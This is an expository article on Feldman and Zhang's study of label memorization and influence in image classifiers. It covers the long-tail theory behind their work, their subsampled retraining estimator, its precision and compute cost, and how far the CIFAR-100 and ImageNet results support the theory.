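# Feldman and Zhang's subsampled estimates of memorization and influence in neural networks

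## Label memorization and the long-tail theory

In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020), Vitaly Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang tested a theory Feldman had proposed a year earlier about why memorizing labels is useful. They trained thousands of image classifiers, each on a random 70% of a standard training set. They then compared the classifiers trained with a given image to those trained without it, to estimate how far training had memorized that image's label and how much the image helped in classifying each test image.

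### The puzzle

An image classifier assigns each picture one label from a fixed list. Training adjusts its parameters until its answers match the labels in a training set, and its accuracy on a separate test set then measures how well it generalizes. Deep neural networks typically get 95–100% of the training labels right, but often only 50–80% of the test labels. Large datasets inevitably contain some wrong labels and some pictures with no recognizable trace of their class, so a network with nearly 100% training accuracy has fitted most of those too. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, cites an experiment on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, in which a standard network fitted 91% of the labels even though all of them were random. Its test error was 99.9%.

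Classical learning theory gives no reason to fit outliers. It bounds the error on new data by the error on the training data plus a term that grows with the complexity of the model. Fitting an outlier adds complexity without improving accuracy on any other image, so a well-tuned algorithm should leave the outlier misclassified. Later work proved that fitting the training data perfectly does no harm in some settings. But Feldman points out that methods that leave some labels unfitted do just as well in those settings, so these results don't explain why the most accurate classifiers on so many benchmarks fit all their training data.

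### Memorization and influence

Feldman defines the memorization of a label by a comparison. Let S be a training set of n examples, A a training algorithm, and h the model that comes out of it. For example i, with picture xᵢ and label yᵢ:

mem(A, S, i) = Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ, trained on S] − Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ, trained on S without i]

The influence of example i on another example is the probability that a model trained with i predicts the other example correctly, minus the same probability for a model trained without i. Memorization is an example's influence on itself. The probabilities are taken over the randomness in training, such as the random starting weights. Retraining on everything except one example is the leave-one-out method, which is much older than deep learning.

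Suppose a dataset of animal photographs has hundreds of owls on branches, facing the camera. If one of them is left out of training, 98% of models still label it "owl", compared with 99% when it is included, so its memorization is 0.01. Another photograph, correctly labeled, shows an owl in flight from directly below, and nothing else in the training set resembles it. Without it, 15% of models label it "owl", and with it 95% do, so its memorization is 0.80. A third photograph shows a cat on a sofa, mislabeled "owl". Without it, 1% of models label it "owl", and with it 93% do, so its memorization is 0.92. The memorization score alone does not distinguish the unusual owl from the labeling error, but influence might. If including the flying owl raises the chance of correctly labeling a flying owl in the test set from 20% to 60%, its influence on that test photograph is 0.40, while the mislabeled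 cat does not help with any test photograph.

A network can memorize a photograph's label without storing enough information to reconstruct the photograph. A label from a list of ten carries little more than three bits. Reproducing an input, as when a language model outputs a phone number from its training text, is a different phenomenon with its own theory.

Average memorization in this sense is practically the same as the generalization gap, a measure of overfitting. An example left out of the training set is no different from a fresh test example, so memorization averaged over examples and random draws of the dataset equals the expected test error of a model trained on n − 1 examples minus the expected training error. (The lemma in Feldman's paper reverses the two errors.) A network with 100% training accuracy and 75% test accuracy has an average memorization of about 0.25, whatever the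 cause. The open question is whether an equally accurate algorithm could memorize less.

### The argument, premise by premise

Feldman argues that on some kinds of data, a model cannot reach near-optimal accuracy without memorizing labels. The argument assumes that each class is a mixture of subpopulations, such as one species of bird from one angle against one background. Finely annotated datasets provide good evidence for this. In SUN, an object-detection benchmark, the visible parts of buses and people fall into a few common patterns and many rare ones, and datasets with more than 10,000 fine-grained labels show a similar distribution. But Feldman allows that the subpopulations need not match any human category and may depend on the representation inside the network, so nobody can just list them for ImageNet. *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization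 of Long-Tailed Data* (2026) defines the tail by atypicality instead of frequency. The difference matters because a picture can be atypical without belonging to any group that will turn up again, and in Feldman's argument, memorizing a rare example helps only if others from its subpopulation appear later.

The argument also assumes that the subpopulations' frequencies are unknown before training and long-tailed. Long-tailed here means specifically that a substantial share of the data comes from subpopulations with a frequency of around 1/n, which each contribute about one example to a training set of size n. If every subpopulation were either common or far rarer than that, the training set could still contain many atypical examples, but Feldman shows that ignoring them would barely increase the error on new data.

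The argument also depends on a classifier doing poorly on a subpopulation until the training set includes a member of it. This is plausible for the flying owl but false for many other rare things. If owls in snow look enough like owls on branches, the network will label an owl in snow correctly without having trained on one, so it doesn't need to memorize that label. Whether the premise holds for a rare group depends on how hard its labels are to infer from other labeled examples. In *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025) trained networks to add up three digits shown as images, and mixed in characters from another alphabet, each of which appeared exactly once in training. Networks that had memorized the training data could handle test inputs that combined two of these characters, which no training input did. Networks kept from memorizing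 by strong regularization did significantly worse. Memorizing a label seen once can thus help outside its own subpopulation, though only in architectures that process each image separately before adding.

The argument then depends on singletons, the training examples that are the only ones from their subpopulation. Some come from subpopulations with frequency near 1/n, and memorizing one of these improves accuracy on about 1/n of all future data. Others come from subpopulations so rare that no test set will include another member. An algorithm that sees only one example from each subpopulation cannot distinguish the two kinds.

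In one of Feldman's examples, half the data comes from n/2 subpopulations of frequency 1/n, and the other half from n²/2 subpopulations of frequency 1/n². A training set will then contain roughly 0.18n singletons worth memorizing, from the first half, and 0.5n worthless ones, from the second. An algorithm that knows the true frequencies could skip all the worthless ones and lose at most 1/n in accuracy. An algorithm that doesn't know them has to memorize both kinds or lose the benefit of the useful ones.

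In the mathematical model, an algorithm cannot tell a mislabeled singleton from a rare but correctly labeled one, because a singleton there is a point with no features. Real photographs have content that an algorithm might use to tell the two apart. Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, looked for such a signal. They trained a network on half of a dataset, continued training it on the other half, and recorded when it began to get each example from the first half wrong. The network forgot mislabeled examples quickly and rare ones slowly. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, they changed 10% of labels at random, and the time of forgetting identified the changed labels with a score of 0.94, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This result does not count against Feldman's premise, which concerns wrong labels on pictures that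 have no correctly labeled neighbors, because random changes land mostly on ordinary pictures that have many. In the synthetic data that Maini and colleagues built to compare mislabeled examples with rare ones, the mislabeled examples also came only from the common groups.

### Coupling

The argument so far treats each subpopulation as a single point that recurs exactly. Real photographs do not recur exactly, and an algorithm could in principle fit a training photograph without changing its predictions on any other. Feldman therefore assumes coupling, which means that the model's predictions on a training example must resemble its predictions on a fresh member of the same subpopulation. For singletons, the two distributions of predictions may differ by at most 1 − λ₁ in total variation distance, which is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any set of labels. The extra error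 from leaving a singleton unfitted is then multiplied by λ₁. When λ₁ = 1, fitting one photograph of a flying owl is as good as fitting them all, and when λ₁ = 0, the argument shows no benefit from fitting singletons.

Coupling is the least secure premise for neural networks. A nearest-neighbor classifier, which copies the label of the closest training example, has full coupling if the subpopulations are well separated. Feldman also proves strong coupling for certain linear classifiers, but his worked example uses on the order of n² dimensions, far more than the few thousand features in the last hidden layer of a typical network. The case for coupling in deep networks rests on their resemblance to these simpler methods.

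Xu and Chen (2025), in *Rethinking Benign Overfitting in Two-Layer Neural Networks*, analyze a model closer to a real network. Each picture contains a feature common to its class and a patch of "noise" particular to that picture. Memorizing the noise improves accuracy on atypical pictures when the noise is correlated strongly enough within a class relative to across classes. When that correlation and the common feature are both weak, test error stays above a fixed constant however well the network fits its training data, so coupling depends on the data as much as on the algorithm.

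Bolatov, Tezekbayev and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Tail Theory under Gaussian Mixtures*, study the theory in another simple geometric model. One class is a single Gaussian cluster, and the other has a large cluster on one side of it and a small one on the far side. A linear classifier cannot fit the small cluster. If that cluster makes up a fraction 1 − p of its class, the error stays at about (1 − p)/2 or more, even when the clusters are far apart. A classifier that models the small cluster separately can bring the error close to zero, though the difference between the two classifiers' errors narrows as the small cluster's share shrinks. This confirms that a model needs the capacity to represent rare groups. However, the small cluster is a fixed share of the data and has many members in a large sample, so the result does not show whether a model needs to memorize single, doubtful examples.

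### The price of an unfitted singleton

Feldman turns the argument into a bound. Take the error of the best possible algorithm, given the same data and the same prior beliefs about frequencies and labels. Any other algorithm's excess over it satisfies

excess error ≥ τ₁ × (expected number of singletons the algorithm gets wrong)

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

Here α is the frequency of one subpopulation, drawn from the prior. The chance that a subpopulation of frequency α appears exactly once among n examples is proportional to α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹, so τ₁ is the average frequency of a subpopulation given that it appeared once. A mistake about such a subpopulation will recur, on average, on a fraction τ₁ of future data.

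Feldman gives a numerical example using the Zipf distribution, in which the i-th most common item has frequency proportional to 1/i, with 50,000 subpopulations and n = 50,000 training examples. Each singleton the algorithm fails to fit lowers accuracy by about 0.47/n, five times the loss if the singleton were known to come from the rarest subpopulation. Singletons make up about 17% of the training set. For ten balanced classes, Feldman puts the total excess error at about 7%, on top of an unavoidable 15%. Multiplying the rounded figures gives closer to 8%, but the excess falls to 7% if the algorithm guesses at random among the ten classes and so gets a tenth of the singletons right. With two classes the excess is 4%.

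In October 2026, Assylbekov and Takhanov's *Posterior Frequencies and the Cost of Not Fitting* showed that the bound is false as a general theorem. The proof estimates a subpopulation's frequency from its own count alone, but frequencies sum to one, so the other counts are also informative. In their smallest counterexample, with three points and three draws, τ₁ is 0.3317, while the expected frequency of the singleton, given that another point appeared twice, is 0.3302. An algorithm that errs only on samples of that kind has slightly less excess error than the bound requires. With priors chosen separately for each sample size, the overstatement grows exponentially, although both the true and the claimed excess error shrink to zero.

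The damage to the argument is limited. Assylbekov and Takhanov replace τ₁ with the expected frequency given the whole sample, and with that change an unfitted example still always adds to the expected error. The Zipf figures also remain correct for the algorithm they describe, because if an algorithm guesses on every singleton regardless of the rest of the sample, averaging over samples gives exactly τ₁. But there is no longer a proof that every algorithm, including one that fails selectively, has at least this much added error. How far an algorithm could fall below that bound for a fixed long-tailed prior is an open question.

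### Wrong labels, and whole inputs

The bound assumes correct labels, and Feldman extends it to noisy ones. If the training set has hundreds of cats on sofas, the neighbors of the cat labeled "owl" make the right label plain, and fitting the wrong one is unnecessary and may do harm. But if a blurred shape with no neighbors is labeled "owl", and labels of this sort are right four times in five, "owl" is still the best available guess, and an algorithm that doesn't fit it loses accuracy on average. The average loss is τ₁ multiplied by the difference in probability between the given label and the next most likely one. Fitting such labels therefore improves accuracy overall, though the network will sometimes memorize an error. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) notes that memorizing both tail examples and errors helps at low noise rates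 and can hurt at high ones.

Networks also fit the cat on the sofa, though under the theory this has no direct benefit. Feldman's explanation is that errors in benchmark datasets fall mostly on atypical pictures, so researchers have come to use algorithms tuned to memorize aggressively. This is a reasonable guess about how the field developed, but it is not part of the proof.

Singletons are also central to the theory of why models store whole inputs. Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020), in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, construct tasks in which any nearly optimal algorithm must encode a constant fraction of all the information in its training set, most of it irrelevant to the task. With one example of a group, an algorithm cannot determine which details define the group and which are accidental, so it has to keep them all. The proofs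 assume that subpopulations are independent of one another, which Brown and colleagues call a significant simplification for language or images. Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025), in *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*, show that models need to memorize less when they have more data. In one basic clustering problem with d-dimensional data, the surplus information a model must hold falls roughly as d/n, where n is now the number of examples from the cluster.

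### Why the test had to be indirect

Feldman's model assumes that the frequencies of the subpopulations were drawn from a prior distribution. Nobody can observe this prior for ImageNet, which is a single dataset with unlabeled subpopulations. Feldman and Zhang therefore accept that the theory "cannot be directly verified".

Arpit and colleagues reported in 2017 that some forms of regularization reduce a network's ability to fit random labels without greatly reducing its accuracy on real ones, and they concluded that memorization is not needed for learning. Feldman replied that nearly all of those regularized networks had still memorized many real labels, since they fitted their training labels almost perfectly but reached a test accuracy of at most 78%.

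Feldman and Zhang tested measurable predictions of the theory. Networks should memorize the labels of many training examples, and removing those examples from training should lower test accuracy. There should also be many pairs of training and test pictures in which memorizing the training picture's label makes the network much more likely to classify the test picture correctly. In most of these pairs, the test picture should depend on a single training picture, because a training picture is hard to distinguish from an outlier only when it is the sole example of its kind. Testing these predictions by leave-one-out would require retraining many times for every example in the dataset, so they averaged over random subsets instead.

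## Estimating memorization and influence by retraining on random subsets

Training is partly random, so a network trained without a given picture may classify it correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. Estimating the probability of a correct answer takes on the order of 1/σ² runs if the estimate is to have a standard deviation of σ. Leave-one-out estimation requires a separate batch of runs for each of the n training pictures, or about n/σ² runs in total. For 50,000 pictures and a σ of 0.1, that is about 5 million runs.

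A single run per picture would not be enough, because results vary too much between runs. Wang and Jia (2022), in *Data Banzhaf*, estimated how much each of 20 CIFAR-10 pictures added to a network's overall accuracy, using five random seeds. The leave-one-out rankings from different seeds had an average correlation of about 0.001, where 1 is perfect agreement. Memorization rankings should be less noisy, because a picture usually affects the prediction of its own label much more than it affects overall accuracy. But *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) also rejects comparing single pairs of models as too noisy.

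### One pool of models for every example

Feldman and Zhang measure the effect of adding an example to a random subset of the training set instead of to all the rest of it. For a subset size m smaller than n, they define the subsampled influence of example i on a labeled example z as

infl_m(A, S, i, z) = E[infl(A, S_I∪{i}, i, z)]

Here I is a random set of m − 1 of the other training examples, and S_I∪{i} contains those examples and example i. The expectation is over the random choice of I. When z is example i itself, the result is the subsampled memorization of i. The comparison still measures the effect of a single example, because both sides leave out the same other examples.

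An average of differences equals a difference of averages, so the models trained with example i don't have to be matched one by one with models trained without it. Also, a random subset of size m that happens to contain i has the same distribution as i plus m − 1 random others. One pool of models can therefore serve every example. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Draw t random subsets of the training set, each of size m.
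2. Train one model on each subset, and record which training and test pictures it classifies correctly.
3. For each training picture, find the share of correct answers on it among the models trained with it, and subtract the share among the models trained without it. The difference estimates its memorization.
4. For each test picture, do the same subtraction with the same two groups of models. The difference estimates the training picture's influence on that test picture.

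Feldman and Zhang set m = 0.7n. They ran 4,000 trials on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 4,000 on CIFAR-100, which has 50,000 small training images in 100 classes. Each training picture was therefore in the training subset of about 2,800 models and absent from about 1,200. For the photograph of an owl in flight, the counts might look like this:

| Picture to classify | Correct, of 2,800 models trained with the flying owl | Correct, of 1,200 models trained without it | Difference |
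|---|---|---|---|
| The flying owl itself | 2,660 (95%) | 180 (15%) | 0.80 |
| A flying owl in the test set | 1,680 (60%) | 240 (20%) | 0.40 |
| A bus in the test set | 2,240 (80%) | 960 (80%) | 0.00 |

The two groups of models also differ in which other pictures they were trained on, but those pictures were drawn at random, so their effects average out. To score another training picture, one regroups the same 4,000 models by whether their subsets included it. On CIFAR-100, with 10,000 test pictures, the 4,000 training runs yield 500 million influence estimates.

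The method works much less well for groups of examples. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), a survey that calls the method "Downsampling", notes that the share of subsets that contain or exclude an entire group shrinks geometrically with the group's size. When m = 0.7n, only about six subsets in a million leave out all of ten given pictures. Feldman and Zhang therefore had to train new models to measure how much accuracy falls when all the highly memorized examples are removed together.

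### How precise the estimates are

Feldman and Zhang prove a bound on the estimation error. If p is the smaller of m/n and 1 − m/n, and μᵢ is the estimate from t training runs, then

E[(infl_m(A, S, i, z) − μᵢ)²] ≤ 1/(pt) + 1/((1 − p)t) + e^(−pt/16)/2

The two fractions reflect sampling noise in the two groups of models, with the smaller group contributing more. The exponential term accounts for the unlikely case that a group gets less than half its expected number of models in the random draws. With m = 0.7n, p is 0.3, and the exponential is negligible for thousands of trials. The square root of the bound is about 0.049 for 2,000 trials, the number Feldman and Zhang ran on ImageNet, and 0.035 for 4,000.

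The real errors are at most about half as large. The proof splits the t runs into two sets, with subsets of size m for models that include example i and size m − 1 for models that exclude it. The *Supplemental Material for "What Neural Networks Memorize and Why"* notes that one picture more or less makes essentially no difference, so Feldman and Zhang trained all t models on subsets of size m and used every model. The proof also allows for groups of only half the expected size. With groups of 2,800 and 1,200, the standard error is 0.017 in the noisiest case, where both groups classify a picture correctly half the time. It is 0.011 for the flying owl and about 0.004 for an ordinary owl that 99% of one group and 98% of the other get right.

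Ranking examples may take far fewer models. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* applies the same kind of estimator to text, with 400 models. Rankings from separate groups of those models agreed closely, and the agreement began to level off at about 96 models per group.

### The size of the subsets

A larger subset size m brings the estimate closer to the leave-one-out value but leaves fewer models trained without each picture. In the noisiest case, the number of models needed for a given precision is proportional to 1/(q(1 − q)), where q = m/n is the fraction of the data in each subset. Compared with m = 0.5n, 0.7n takes about 1.2 times as many models, 0.9n takes 2.8 times as many, and 0.99n takes 25 times as many. Feldman and Zhang preferred 0.7n to 0.5n because models trained on 70% of the data are closer in accuracy to models trained on all of it. On CIFAR-100, their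 ResNet50 image classifiers reached 72.3% test accuracy with 70% of the data and about 76% with all of it.

Feldman and Zhang also justify their measure by saying that subsampled influence at m = n/2 is closely related to the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that credits each player with the average amount they add to a group of other players. They mistakenly describe the Shapley value as an average over uniformly random subsets, nearly all of which contain about half the data. That average is a different rule, the Banzhaf value. Wang and Jia explain that the Banzhaf value gives every subset equal weight, while the Shapley value gives every subset size equal weight. With 50,000 pictures, almost every subset has within a few hundred of 25,000 members, so the Banzhaf value is nearly the same as subsampled influence at m = n/2. The Shapley value gives subsets of 100 pictures as much total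 weight as subsets of 25,000, so an ordinary owl would get credit for helping networks trained on hardly any other owls. That credit has little bearing on whether a network trained on hundreds of owls has to memorize that owl's label.

The correction gives the method a better justification than the original remark did. Wang and Jia prove that, among a broad family of such rules, only the Banzhaf value can be computed from a single pool of models by subtracting one average from another. It is also the least sensitive to training noise in the worst case. In their test with 20 images, Banzhaf rankings from different seeds had an average correlation of 0.86, compared with 0.04 for Shapley rankings.

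### Subsampled estimates and true leave-one-out

A NeurIPS reviewer of Feldman and Zhang's paper objected that they had not compared their estimates with direct leave-one-out estimates, and suggested doing so on a small dataset. Feldman and Zhang replied that their algorithm is formally equivalent to the naive way of estimating subsampled influence, except that it estimates every value at once, and that subsampled influence is not equal to leave-one-out influence. Both points are correct, and the error bound establishes that the estimates of subsampled influence are accurate. But their paper describes the estimators as "essentially as accurate as true leave-one-out influences", and neither the bound nor any of their experiments supports that.

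A picture with one close match can have a considerably higher subsampled memorization score than leave-one-out score. Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026), in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that if two pictures resemble each other and nothing else in the dataset, neither gets a high score even if the network memorizes both. Suppose the training set has two near-identical photographs of the flying owl, and either one is enough to raise accuracy on both from 15% to 95%. The leave-one-out memorization of each is then zero, because the other remains in the training set. In the subsampled version, the other photograph is missing from 30% of the subsets, so each scores 0.3 × 0.80 = 0.24. With three such photographs, each scores about 0.07.

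The subsampled estimate of an ambiguous image's memorization could also be lower than its full-data value. In *Characterizing Structural Regularities of Labeled Data in Overparameterized Models* (2020), Jiang, Zhang and colleagues studied the held-out half of the estimator, the accuracy on an example among models trained without it. They averaged this accuracy over subsets ranging from 10% to 90% of the data and called the result the consistency score. Networks fit nearly all their training labels, so at any one subset size, memorization is roughly one minus the held-out accuracy. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, they trained 2,000 models at each size. The most typical images had high held-out accuracy even with small subsets. The lowest-ranked images, many of them mislabeled, ambiguous or atypical, had low accuracy even with 90% of the data. For ambiguous images, more data lowered the held-out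 accuracy, because common patterns pulled the predictions toward the wrong class.

The average difference between the subsampled and full-data memorization scores is probably small. Average memorization is close to the gap between training and test accuracy, and on CIFAR-100, test accuracy was less than four percentage points lower for networks trained on 70% of the data than for those trained on all of it. If both sets of networks fit nearly all their training labels, the average subsampled score is about 0.04 higher than the full-data score.

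Kozal, Wasilewski and colleagues (2025), in *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?*, later made a rough version of the comparison the reviewer had asked for. They compared leave-one-out scores for 150 CIFAR-100 images with subsampled estimates from 250 models, each trained on half the data. The correlation was 0.76 and the rank correlation 0.71. But they trained only one network without each image and one on the full dataset, so the leave-one-out scores were noisy, which would tend to lower the correlation. The result is good evidence that the two measures identify many of the same images, but it does not show that their values match.

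### The computing cost

The *Supplemental Material* gives training times but no totals. Each ImageNet model took 100 passes through its training data, at about half an hour per pass on eight Nvidia P100 graphics processors (GPUs). That is 400 GPU-hours per model and about 800,000 for 2,000 models, or roughly 90 years on a single GPU. Each CIFAR-100 model took 160 passes of a minute and a half on one GPU, or four hours, so 4,000 models took about 16,000 GPU-hours. At the same four hours per model, the 5 million runs for leave-one-out would take 20 million GPU-hours, and the estimates would be much less precise.

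The amount of computation required also limited which networks Feldman and Zhang could study. Their ImageNet models reached only about 73% accuracy when trained on the full dataset, because training 2,000 state-of-the-art models was not feasible. Another reviewer doubted that the method would be useful for finding outliers or explaining predictions when techniques that needed less computation existed. Feldman and Zhang answered that they did not know of a more efficient way to estimate the influence of every training example on every test example with comparable quality. They also tried to reduce the computation their own method needed.

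### Retraining only the last layer

In a classification network, the layers before the last turn an image into a list of numbers, called its representation, and the last layer turns the representation into a label. Feldman and Zhang trained one ResNet50 on all of CIFAR-100 and stored the representation of every image. For each of 4,000 random subsets, they trained only a new last layer on the stored representations. Each last layer took 40 passes of half a second to train, compared with 160 passes of a minute and a half for a full network, so training was 720 times faster. It seemed plausible that the last layer could do the memorizing, since it has more than 200,000 adjustable parameters for 50,000 images.

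The shortcut of retraining only the last layer failed. Only 38 training images had memorization estimates above 0.25, compared with 18,099 under full retraining. It still produced 457 pairs of training and test images with influence estimates of at least 0.15, but most of these pairs had no visible similarity.

This happens because the stored representations came from a network trained on every image and its label. Suppose that network had memorized the flying owl by giving it a representation close to those of ordinary owls. A new last layer trained without the flying owl would still label it correctly, because the ordinary owls are enough to place the boundary. The model as a whole would still have been trained on the picture. The test accuracies are consistent with this explanation. New last layers trained with 70% of the labels reached 75.8%, almost the same as the original network's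 75.9%, while networks trained from scratch on 70% of the data reached only 72.3%.

Feldman and Zhang conclude that most memorization happens in the representation, not in the last layer. The experiment supports this for networks trained in the usual way, with all layers trained together. It does not show which of the earlier layers are responsible, or whether the last layer could memorize the labels if the representation had not already done so. A reviewer suggested retraining the last two or three layers to locate the memorization more precisely, which Feldman and Zhang left for later work.

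Becker and colleagues used a different test to examine the layers separately. They gave each ImageNet picture an extra random label and trained a small classifier after each block of layers to predict it, without letting the random labels affect the rest of the network. The classifier after the first block got almost none of the random labels right, while the one at the end of the network got about 70% right. Deep representations therefore contain enough detail about individual pictures to tell many of them apart. This is not the same as memorizing a picture's real label, and on CIFAR-100 the accuracy of these predictions for each image had a correlation of only 0.08 with Feldman and Zhang's memorization scores. Kozal and colleagues note that researchers still disagree about where memorization takes place, with some evidence pointing to the last layers and some to neurons scattered throughout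 the network.

### The released estimates and models

Feldman and Zhang published their memorization and influence estimates for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, so other researchers can use them without repeating the training. Google Research's *Heldout Influence Estimation* (2020) also provides trained models from this work and from the consistency-score study, in files totaling 239 gigabytes for CIFAR-10, 244 for CIFAR-100 and 367 for ImageNet. The files list the training images in each model's subset and record whether the model classified each training, left-out and test image correctly. These records are enough to compute memorization and influence estimates, and researchers can run the models on new images to estimate influence on those too. The released CIFAR-100 models use the Inception architecture, but the published CIFAR-100 estimates come from ResNet50, so estimates computed from the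 released models will not match the published ones exactly.

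## What the experiments found and how far they support the theory

Feldman and Zhang ran their estimator on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, using ResNet50 networks for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet and a smaller network for MNIST. They included MNIST mainly for contrast. Its digits vary little and each class has thousands of examples, compared with 500 in CIFAR-100, so the theory predicts little need for memorization.

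Memorization was common in the other two datasets. In CIFAR-100, 18,099 of the 50,000 training pictures (36%) had memorization scores of at least 0.25, and in ImageNet about 32% had scores of at least 0.3. Pictures with scores near 0 looked typical of their class, while those with scores near 1 were atypical, ambiguous or mislabeled. This fits the theory, but high scores follow from any large gap between training and test accuracy, and a network could in principle memorize a third of its labels without classifying test pictures any better. Feldman and Zhang therefore had to show that the memorized examples improve accuracy on test pictures.

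### Removing the memorized examples

Feldman and Zhang first measured marginal utility, the test accuracy a network loses when it trains without a given set of examples. Removing the 32% of ImageNet pictures with memorization of at least 0.3 lowered accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with about 2.6 points for an equally large random set.

The difference is modest, but the memorized set includes the mislabeled pictures, and removing those should not hurt accuracy. Feldman and Zhang suggest that most of the randomly chosen pictures were easy ones whose removal made no difference. That explanation does not require a long tail, because a picture on the border between two common groups would also be hard to predict from the rest of the data and informative to train on. Removing a third of the dataset also takes away whole clusters of similar atypical pictures, so the drop in accuracy does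 not show what any single picture contributes.

### High-influence pairs

In the second test, Feldman and Zhang looked for individual training pictures that help with individual test pictures. A pair counts as high-influence if the training picture has a memorization score of at least 0.25 and an influence of at least 0.15 on a test picture of the same class. The owl in flight and its counterpart in the test set would qualify, with a memorization score of 0.80 and an influence of 0.40. Feldman and Zhang required the classes to match because the theory explains only help within a subpopulation, and because this reduces noise in the selection.

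| Dataset | High-influence pairs | Test pictures in them | Share of the test set | Test pictures with only one influential training picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 35 | 33 | 0.33% | 31 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,015 | 888 | 8.88% | 774 |
| ImageNet | 1,641 | 1,462 | 2.92% | 1,298 |

Even the 35 pairs in MNIST had not been found before. Feldman and Zhang mention an unsuccessful 2019 search for such pairs in MNIST, which they take as confirmation that leave-one-out requires too much computation even on that small dataset. The two pictures in most pairs visibly resemble each other. The printed pairs were chosen by code, given in the *Supplemental Material*, that spread them evenly over the range of influence, so they are not just the most striking ones.

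The last column of the table matters because, in the theory, only singletons are hard to tell from mislabeled pictures. If ten training pictures of flying owls all helped with the same test picture, a network could learn the group like any other pattern, without also having to memorize useless labels.

Among test pictures with at least one influential training picture, 87% on CIFAR-100 and 89% on ImageNet have only one. These percentages are weaker evidence than they seem, because the estimator understates shared influence, just as it lowers the memorization scores of near-identical pictures. If either of two training pictures is enough to raise the accuracy on a test picture, each reaches the influence threshold of 0.15 only if the rise is at least 0.5. If any one of three is enough, none reaches the threshold. Most of the test pictures counted would therefore have a single influential training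 picture even if shared influence were common. The total number of test pictures with an influential training picture, 774 on CIFAR-100 and 1,298 on ImageNet, supports the theory better than the percentages do.

### The threshold and repeatability

CIFAR-100 has about 1.8 million combinations of a memorized training picture and a test picture of the same class, so even rare estimation errors could produce many false pairs. To choose the threshold, Feldman and Zhang ran the whole selection on CIFAR-100 twice, with a separate set of 2,000 trials each time. At a threshold of 0.15, the runs selected 1,095 and 1,062 pairs, and about 82% of the pairs from each run also appeared in the other. Agreement was clearly lower at thresholds near 0.1.

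Pairs with no real influence can hardly account for the remaining 18%. With 2,000 trials the standard error is at most about 0.024, so the threshold of 0.15 is at least six standard errors above zero. Most of the disagreement must come from pairs with a real influence close to 0.15, which noise pushes above the threshold in one run but not the other. If weak influences are more common than strong ones, noise also pushes more pairs above the threshold than below it. That would explain why the main estimates, which are less noisy because they use 4,000 trials, contain only 1,015 pairs.

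Feldman and Zhang also compared ResNet50 with three other convolutional networks: ResNet18, Inception and DenseNet100. The networks memorized many of the same pictures and shared many of the high-influence pairs. The estimates differed more between networks whose accuracies were further apart. *The Mirrored Influence Hypothesis* (2024) describes a method that needs no retraining. For a handful of Feldman and Zhang's published CIFAR-100 pairs, it recovered the same training pictures, though the results were compared only by eye.

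The scores depend on what else is in the dataset. Kozal and colleagues estimated memorization for the same ten CIFAR-100 classes in training sets of 10, 20, 50 and 100 classes, and the scores rose with the number of classes. They attribute this to the network's limited capacity, which forces it to learn more general features when there are more classes. The rise could also come from having more wrong labels to confuse a picture with. Either way, a high score reflects more than how rare a picture's subpopulation is.

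### Removing the training pictures in the pairs

To check the train-test pairs directly, Feldman and Zhang trained CIFAR-100 networks without the training pictures in those pairs, which were at most 1,015 of the 50,000. Over 100 runs, average test accuracy fell 2.54 points, from 76.06% to 73.52%. On the 888 test pictures in the pairs, it fell from 72.14% to 45.38%. That drop accounts for 2.38 of the 2.54 points, and the remainder is within one standard deviation. The removed pictures had therefore helped almost exclusively with the test pictures in the pairs.

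This is the most convincing result. The networks were newly trained, so noise in the original trials cannot explain the pairs. They were also trained on the full dataset apart from the removed pictures, so the influence does not depend on leaving out a random 30% of the data.

However, removing these thousand or so training pictures would probably lower accuracy by much less than 2.54 points on a new test set, because Feldman and Zhang chose them for their effect on this one. A new test set would contain other rare pictures, which would match other training pictures. About 2.4 points of accuracy on data like CIFAR-100 should still depend on close matches of this kind.

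### Near-duplicates

A NeurIPS reviewer of Feldman and Zhang's paper suspected that the pairs came from a flaw in the datasets. If a dataset contains many near-duplicates, a random split will put some of them in the training set and their matches in the test set. The reviewer argued that a truly rare training picture would be very unlikely to have a match in the test set, and that the theory would matter less for datasets without this flaw.

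Near-duplicates are common in CIFAR-100. Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do We Train on Test Data?*, used a network's representations to find the closest training picture to each test picture, and one person then inspected the closest matches. They found training-set duplicates for 891 of the 10,000 test pictures. Most were edited versions of the same shot, but the count also includes different pictures that look almost identical. They replaced the duplicates with new pictures to make a test set called ciFAIR-100, on which the error rates of six networks were 2.3 to 3.5 points higher. Both figures are close to those of Feldman and Zhang, who found 888 test pictures in high-influence pairs and an accuracy loss of 2.54 points.

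Yet the two groups of test pictures cannot be the same. Barz and Denzler's ResNet-110 misclassified only 2.9% of the test pictures with duplicates, or about 26. Feldman and Zhang's networks, with the full training set, misclassified 28% of the 888 test pictures in their pairs, or about 247. If both kinds of network misclassify duplicates at about the same rate, then at least 220 of the 888 have no duplicate. The real number is probably much higher, since the networks would also classify many pictures without duplicates correctly. Many duplicates would also not form a high-influence pair. A copy of an ordinary owl picture has almost no influence, because hundreds of other owl pictures support the same label.

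Feldman and Zhang agreed that influences above 0.4 almost always come from near-duplicates or photographs from the same series. But more than 80% of the influences they found were below 0.4, and most of those came from pictures that looked very similar but weren't from the same series. In their reply to the reviewer, they accepted that duplicates may make memorization unnaturally important for CIFAR and ImageNet, but maintained that it would still be important without them.

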